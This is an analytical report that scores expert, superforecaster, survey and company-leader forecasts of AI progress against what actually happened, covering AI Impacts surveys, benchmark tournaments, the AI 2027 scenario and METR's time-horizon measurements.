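Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. The combined forecast reaches a 50% probability in 2073, 26 years later than the usual figure. Nearly all the difference comes from including occupations. When he analysed the two questions separately with his own methods, the 50% dates were very close to the published ones.

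Combining the answers is reasonable if the two questions describe the same event. If many respondents thought the question about occupations was about physical work or adoption, 2073 is an average of two different milestones and is little use for predicting either. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement.

He has a stronger case against reporting HLMI alone. He checked 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh gave both. Someone who learned about the survey from these publications would probably not know that the same researchers gave a date in the next century when asked a similar question.

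He also recommends giving a range instead of a single year. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Even this range doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. The middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60% by 2048. The narrow band around the curve in AI Impacts' own graph shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, not how closely researchers agreed.

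### Coding and mathematics forecasts against events

HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can score those dates yet. However, AI Impacts also asked in 2023 about 39 narrower tasks, and around 250 people answered about each. It defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced AI companies or laboratories could, if it chose to, get AI to do the task within a year.

Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, and the same for downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. Coding agents now build working websites from a written description, so the payment site is very probably feasible already, and the forecast for it was good or perhaps a little too late.

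The wording could cover either a shop's website that passes card details to an existing payment company or a service that moves the money itself, which is much harder to build. The definition also requires only that a leading laboratory could succeed given a year to work on it. The result is a forecast of a first demonstration, and a bank would learn little from it about when such code will be ready for production.

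Another answer about coding looks worse. When AI Impacts asked people to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be fully automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers. Some of these people may have meant mathematicians or AI researchers rather than programmers, and they could still prove right, since the last occupations have not been automated yet. But AI has since advanced fastest in programming and mathematics.

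The forecasts about mathematics were far too late. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for top journals and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054 in the December 2024 survey.

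In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. The December 2024 respondents had expected a wait of about 29 years, but it took 21 months, so they were wrong by a factor of about 17. The error is even larger under AI Impacts' definition, which counts a task as feasible once a laboratory could do it within a year. That may have been well before September.

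A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of success by 2026. A respondent who expected the same chance of success each year, and even odds of success within 29 years, would give about a 4% chance to the first 21 months. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, but these researchers also thought that publishable theorems would take decades, and AI passed that milestone at the same time. The misses are related, but they suggest that respondents misjudged mathematics in general and were not just unlucky about one problem.

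Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between steady work and new ideas may explain why the coding forecast was so much better. In 2023, language models could already write short programs, so building a whole website seemed to need only more steady work. Proving a famous conjecture seemed to require an insight that nobody knew how to produce. Few AI researchers are research mathematicians, so many were probably guessing how far existing methods could go in mathematics.

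Mathematics alone does not show that the surveys are always too pessimistic. Earlier, all the forecasts that had come due were too early simply because the milestone had not arrived, but here there is the opposite bias. If most of the 50% dates lie after 2026, most of the milestones that have arrived by now must have arrived before those dates, while those that will be late can't be counted yet. For example, respondents gave 17 years for a robot to wire a new house, which could still turn out to be too soon. A fairer test would add up the probabilities that respondents gave for all 39 tasks by the end of 2026 and compare the total with the number of tasks that AI can now do.

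### Who answers, and what they know

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, so its results could be misleading if people with unusual views were more likely to reply. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and women were 66% as likely.

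People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as others, and those who responded expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for this would make the forecast date slightly earlier. Grace also shows that people who had barely thought about the effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk of human extinction as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the risk figures, but the comparison doesn't cover the HLMI dates.

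Who is invited to a survey may affect its results more than who replies. AI Impacts contacts researchers who publish at conferences, many of whom work at universities. People interviewed for The Attack Surface, a newsletter, said that leading researchers at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic often sincerely believe that AI able to improve itself is a few years away, while academics discuss the idea less and are more sceptical. Company researchers can see models before release, which should help them forecast the next year or two, but they also have money and reputations invested in fast progress.

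Few respondents are experts in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Their research, such as building a better image-recognition system, doesn't require them to estimate how quickly the whole field will advance. Half had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, and only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The survey took about 15 minutes. Wise's study of much older predictions suggests that being well informed about a field, as these respondents are, may not help much in forecasting it.

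Respondents also seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed. When AI Impacts asked how much their view of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". But of those asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years, 15% put the chance at 4% or less and another 15% put it at 75% or more. Researchers who think most of their colleagues agree with them have little reason to look for opposing arguments.

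### Learning or reacting to news

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and her colleagues found that the change of conferences had no notable effect on opinions, so it doesn't explain the 13-year move. Forecasts of full automation also moved earlier between 2016 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that when researchers were asked in 2016 how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation, their median answer was 100. In 2023, the median was 70.

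A researcher's median forecast can reasonably move by decades in response to one piece of moderately strong evidence. Suppose she thinks HLMI will arrive in either 2040 or 2075, and gives 2040 a 30% chance. Her median is 2075. She then sees a model that she considers three times as likely to exist if 2040 is right as if 2075 is. By Bayes' rule, the chance of 2040 rises to 56%, and her median moves to 2040.

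Other answers in the 2023 survey make this explanation less convincing. For the 32 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2022, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average change was only one year. Most of the tasks were expected sooner than HLMI, so their dates had less room to move, but the change was also smaller in proportion. One year is a tenth of the wait for a task ten years away, while the 13-year change for HLMI was about a third of the wait. If researchers had learned that AI was improving faster, their forecasts for particular tasks should have changed more. They may have been reacting partly to the excitement about chatbots.

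Even so, the later results in mathematics don't suggest that they overreacted. They had moved too little. The forecast for solving a famous problem was about 2050 in the 2023 survey and about 2054 in the survey of December 2024, so it seems to have moved slightly later less than two years before AI solved one. (The two figures may come from different ways of combining the answers.)

Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way their own forecasts will move. If they expect to name an earlier date next year, they should name it now. A long series of moves in the same direction therefore suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly to new evidence, while a quick reversal suggests that they overreacted. Four surveys in eight years are too few to apply this test with any confidence.

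Surveying the same people again can show whether they changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which Zhang and colleagues conducted in 2019, was the first survey to do this, with respondents from 2016. Its 296 participants expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. But as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes, Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so much of their data can't be compared directly with the other surveys.

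Readers can also tell more easily whether forecasters are learning when the forecasters say in advance what would surprise them. Lifland and colleagues had published their model's probabilities before METR's report on Anthropic, so anyone can judge whether the surprise justified their new dates. AI Impacts' respondents gave dates and probabilities without saying what would change them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly puts questions to a standing group. Many of these questions are about the next year or two, so members' forecasts can be proved wrong while the panel is still asking them for new ones.

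## Recent forecasts of AI progress scored against results

Since 2021, several groups have collected forecasts of AI progress over the next few months or years and scored them when the forecast dates arrived. Most of these forecasts underestimated progress, some were about right, and a few overestimated it.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. About 60 to 70 people took part through Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. The hardest benchmark was MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems. The best model at the time could solve 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by how high these forecasts were.

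The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, far above the forecasters' 90% range. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where they expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%. Their forecast for a test of video recognition was close. On the fourth benchmark, which measured how accurately image classifiers label pictures altered to cause errors, they expected slightly more progress than there was.

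The size of the MATH error was partly bad luck. Google researchers published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. If they had published it a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. But other forecasters were also too cautious. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast for that year. By 2025, the best models could solve more than 97% of a widely used 500-problem subset.

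*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) evaluates forecasts for June 2023 that Steinhardt had published a year earlier. The record on the MATH benchmark rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the record on the MMLU benchmark rose to 86.4%, at the 66th. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than his. Steinhardt ranked AI experts third and superforecasters fourth, both from a separate tournament, and Hypermind, another forecasting site, last. The ranking is based on only two benchmarks, and he had to judge the tournament's forecasts indirectly because they were for 2024.

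Steinhardt's reasoning is more useful than the ranking. He listed possible improvements, such as better prompting and larger models, and estimated how many points each might add. Most of them happened, and their effects were plausibly about the size he expected, though he forgot that new models would also train on more data. On MMLU, by contrast, Hypermind's median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

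### The 2022 tournament

The experts and superforecasters in Steinhardt's ranking made their forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, its organisers asked 169 people to forecast the answers to 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and to try to persuade each other where they disagreed. By 2025, the answers to 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

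| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes only two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were unrelated, those differences would multiply, making the full set about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. But the outcomes are closer to one surprise than to four, because they all depended on how quickly language models improved.

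Forecasts of the olympiad result became much more accurate as it approached. By March 2025, 21 people had answered Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), and their combined median was December 2025. This question set a stricter condition, since the model had to be available to the public. These later forecasts avoided most of the earlier error but gave three years less warning.

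Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Superforecasters were also closer on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected slower technical progress than the experts did, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

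Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

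### AI Digest's survey of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 sets of answers. Most respondents had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys.

| Question | Value given at the time | Median forecast | Result |
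|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software issues | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
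| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The later values are from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. Annualised revenue is revenue over a short recent period scaled up to a full year.

The medians were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and a little too high on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI at first called the OSWorld forecast fairly close too, but a correction later raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which made the forecast nearly 13 points too low. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Few respondents explained their answers, but some had not extrapolated the earlier scores, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill.

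Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's $4.7 billion baseline, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow to 3.4 times the baseline, and the same multiple of the correct total would have given about $22 billion. By this calculation, the outdated baseline accounts for about half of the error in proportional terms. Epoch AI puts more weight on the companies' growth, which was 4.8-fold, while many respondents assumed two- or threefold.

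People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after 2030 made slightly more accurate forecasts than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. One reason for the similar accuracy may be that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what high scores mean.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in the summer of 2025. The panel consists of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Members of the public answer many of the same questions.

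The panel's early forecasts for FrontierMath were much too low. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most members' forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents had made a much better forecast months earlier with less information, so a lack of evidence at the time doesn't explain the panel's error.

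In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report, says that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. With so few problems, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems on a set of 15. The forecast for 2026 was too low on either figure, but the test is too small to show by how much.

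The longest measured 80% time horizon nearly reached the panel's median year-end forecasts while the survey was still open. When the survey began on 20 April 2026, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports.

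Members also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Together, the experts' two medians imply a sudden, sharp slowdown. The horizon would double about every seven months as it rose from 1.5 to 3.4 hours during 2026, but would then take well over two years per doubling to reach eight hours in 2030. Some experts may have had reasons to expect this, but it is at least as likely that many thought of eight hours as a long horizon and did not work out how many doublings away it was.

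The same survey covered AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a highly skilled professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

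The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees, so it is not the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. Multiplying the two median answers gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall probability reaches 50% around 2057.

### Asking what panellists will say

In the panel's first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute asked members what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although members had not given probabilities for the scenarios.

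Critics objected that a share of votes is different from a probability. One member might be certain that the panel will split in 2030, with 23% choosing the rapid scenario. Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose it, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, but the first thinks the rapid scenario has no chance of winning a majority. Similarly, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win.

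The institute corrected its report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The organisers asked about votes because they can count them and pay forecasters for accuracy, whereas nobody can measure which of three long descriptions best matches the world. The 2026 question about AGI keeps the vote but asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, so the answer is a probability rather than an expected share of votes.

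Some critics also thought that even the slow scenario contained a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Members who expected less progress than this had to choose "slow" as the best match.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems fully automate coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. It gives each measurable prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

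OpenAI, for example, was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had valuations reaching $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later, but OpenAI took about six months, roughly one third of the predicted pace. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%.

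Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the forecast pace. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. With more data, they raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. The estimate therefore changed about as much over six months as it would have if they had chosen a different average.

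*AI 2027* was published about 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the world would take 32 months to reach the point it describes for the start of 2027, arriving in late 2027. At 90%, it would take 23 months, arriving in early spring. Lifland and Kokotajlo warned in February that simply scaling the timeline this way might be too optimistic, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

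Progress in coding time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw only the published curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the project's public forecast.

The scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely. Their median dates were later, because progress could fall behind the scenario by more than it could get ahead, so a pace somewhat below 1 is roughly what they should have expected. They also graded their own predictions, but they published each one with its result.

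Naam is much more critical. He compares the scenario with the length of task that AI completes with 80% success in real work inside AI companies. The scenario's task lengths are 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. The gap with OpenAI is nearly seven doublings, or more than two years of progress even if task lengths in real work doubled every four months, and Naam argues that OpenAI's have been growing more slowly than the forecasts predict. Real work is messier than the benchmark tasks behind the scenario, but Naam's measure is more relevant to people who want to know when AI can do real work.

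### What company leaders and other prominent people predicted

Prominent people often predict AI progress without giving probabilities, so their claims can only be scored as right or wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 such claims, including five whose deadlines had passed by September 2026. Of those five, only the prediction that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 was right.

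Three of the misses came from chief executives. Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a forecast about code. The fourth came from the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme, so one success in five may not be typical of AI forecasts. The verdict on Altman's prediction also depends on what "joining the workforce" means. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year, so some companies were clearly giving agents work, although few people would have called the agents employees.

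Altman has also said that we will see "ten-person, billion-dollar companies pretty soon", which can't be scored because it gives no date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a more precise question, which was when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion. The median expert said 2032.

A few prominent forecasts that looked reckless have held up well. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted AI's advances in mathematics, and the psychologist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027.

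Todd concludes that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about the past 18 months. He suggests assuming that whatever they predict within six months will take six to 18 months. This rough correction seems reasonable for the capabilities of AI models, but it is too small for Musk's forecasts of a million robotaxis or Hinton's of obsolete radiologists. Those were about adoption or replacing people, and both are years late.

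### Whether almost everyone underestimated progress

In October 2026, Todd reviewed forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself, and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less.

There is strong evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress in mathematics, on hard benchmarks and in revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most people also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. However,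 most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output yet.

Forecasts that were too fast have received less attention. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he had found the arguments for very rapid progress fairly compelling and thought that 50% time horizons might reach eight hours by then. According to Cotra, the best model was still at about five hours in January 2026. Greenblatt calculated that horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024, so progress sped up, but much less than he had thought possible.

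Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 are a reason not to read a pattern into a few results. In January she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. In August she judged in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI had done, or very probably could do, about three of the easier tasks, including beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad. She thought it had also more or less done one of the harder tasks, producing research good enough for a top mathematics journal, but was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

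She concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. If her probabilities were right and each task was equally likely to be achieved at any point in the year, she should have expected about three successes by mid-August. She counted about four, which fits her conclusion, but a difference of one could easily be due to chance. Her conclusion also took into account how close AI was to the remaining tasks.

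A longer record is also less one-sided. The State of AI Report (2026) grades 69 one-year predictions that its authors made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. The misses mostly involved things that took longer than a year. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which happened too late to count. In an analysis of the predictions up to 2024 that gave half credit for partial successes, they scored highest on products and company behaviour (75%) and lowest on investment and geopolitics (38%). They graded themselves, so the exact percentages deserve some suspicion.

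Todd's conclusion is therefore right about what AI models could do in 2025 and 2026, but much weaker as a claim about who forecasts well. Suppose a review covers 20 questions, and a forecaster's errors on any two of them have a correlation of 0.5 because all the questions depend on the general pace of AI. The average error is then as uncertain as it would be with about two unrelated questions (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9). Nobody knows the true correlation, but faster progress in language models clearly affected most of the results Todd reviewed.

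When progress is fast, people who always predict fast progress will score better than others, even if their reasons are bad. Greenblatt's more extreme possibility would have scored poorly in 2025 and looked more accurate in 2026. The groups' relative positions have also changed. Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but by 2026 superforecasters were giving earlier dates than experts for both the eight-hour horizon and AGI.

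The choice of questions also favours optimists. Cotra notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Developers can train a model far more easily on problems with checkable answers than on tasks like planning a wedding. A review of mostly benchmark forecasts will tend to show that people underestimated AI, while one that focuses on jobs and institutions might show that they overestimated it.

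### What the more accurate forecasts had in common

We can learn more about forecasting methods from individual questions than from rankings. Several of the worst forecasts started from outdated numbers. AI Digest's revenue figure was four months old, and Hypermind's forecasters expected an MMLU score below what existing methods could already reach. The record can double within a few weeks of a survey opening, so checking the latest result may improve a forecast more than a better theory of AI progress would.

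Forecasters also need to extrapolate on the right scale. Todd writes that he had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. The table shows how much the choice of scale can matter for FrontierMath. It starts from the best score at the end of 2025, 40.7%, and extends the previous year's progress to September 2026 in equal steps of either percentage points or log-odds.

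| Score taken for the end of 2024 | Equal steps in points | Equal steps in log-odds | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| 24% (o3) | 53% | 55% | 94% |

A forecast using log-odds and the older starting score would have been excellent. With the newer o3 score, the choice of scale hardly matters, and both forecasts are far too low. Most of the year's progress came in the single jump to the o3 score, so the trend looked slow over the remaining months. A forecaster should therefore know the latest score but measure the trend over a longer period, and should be suspicious of any result that depends on a single starting point.

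Todd made a related mistake. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and his forecasts were often halfway between that trend and the older trend. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, but he could have shown the uncertainty better by giving a wide range that included both trends.

Clear resolution criteria matter more than question writers tend to expect. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' ability to persuade, but OpenAI then dropped the category, so nobody could score the answers. The median respondent gave the three risk ratings that could be scored a 60%, 30% and 65% chance of rising. All three rose, for a mean Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always answering 50%.

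Cotra's journal question became ambiguous because AI could prove important theorems but perhaps not explain them well enough for publication. Results can also be uncertain when the question is precise. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is much wider than Cotra's forecast range of 15 to 40 hours for the end of 2026.

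### Short-range accuracy and long-range dates

Sarma and colleagues want frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly because the results could show whose longer forecasts deserve more weight. This assumes that people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over longer ones, which nobody has yet shown.

The 2022 tournament is the best test of whether forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions is related to their long-term forecasts. Its organisers divided participants by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others, so knowing who was accurate does not help to choose between their long-term views. The test could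 not show whether those views were right, and it covered risks, not when technologies will arrive.

There is good reason to doubt that skill at one-year forecasts carries over fully to long-range ones. A one-year forecast depends mostly on the latest score and the recent trend, whereas a forecast for 2050 depends on whether the trend will last, whether benchmarks measure the abilities that matter, and how quickly organisations will change. AI Digest's respondents agreed fairly well on short-range questions but disagreed by decades on long-range ones.

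The next set of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Both groups will have been badly wrong if it happens, while a negative result will be little evidence of which group forecast better.

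## Trustworthy coding: from test scores to production use

To find out how far companies can trust AI with production code, researchers have used benchmark tests, code reviews, timed trials and company records.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of software tasks, each with written instructions and a program that marks the result. It pays skilled programmers to attempt the tasks, usually about four people for each, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

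ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × log₂(h/t)

Here p is the agent's chance of succeeding at a task of length t, h is its 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%. The value of β averages roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so the odds of success fall by almost half each time the task length doubles. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%.

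METR usually times people who have never seen the code before. It therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who works on the project every day might need much less.

Many of the human times are also guesses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more.

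Errors in the human times affect the length of the horizon more than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertain times and failed human attempts, and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. But if METR had consistently timed people who were unusually fast or slow, the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast by only about four months at the current pace. If stronger programmers had attempted the harder tasks, the error would be more serious because it would distort the growth rate too. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

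The same proportional increase in the horizon doesn't always require the same improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with the time humans needed, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so some of the growth between 2023 and early 2025 probably required little improvement in ability. The newest models' horizons are well past that range, so their growth can't be discounted for the same reason.

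### What happened to the March 2025 extrapolation

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about 7 hours by November 2026. That month, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

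Kwa and colleagues had also noticed that growth since 2024 looked faster, with a doubling about every four months. Extrapolating at that rate would have given a forecast of 32 hours. Extrapolation therefore worked well, but only for a forecaster who trusted about a year of recent data over the six-year trend. At the time, nobody could have been sure that the faster growth wasn't due to chance.

The same choice still makes a large difference to forecasts.

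| Starting point | Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches 160 hours, about a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour in March 2025 | 7 months | Mid-2029 |
| 27 hours in November 2026 | 7 months | Spring 2028 |
| 27 hours in November 2026 | 3.6 months | Late summer 2027 |

The comparison between 7 and 27 hours is not exact, because METR has changed its tasks twice. In January 2026, it went from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. By May, the new set was also too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks. Changing tasks could easily account for a 50% difference, but probably not all of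 a nearly fourfold one.

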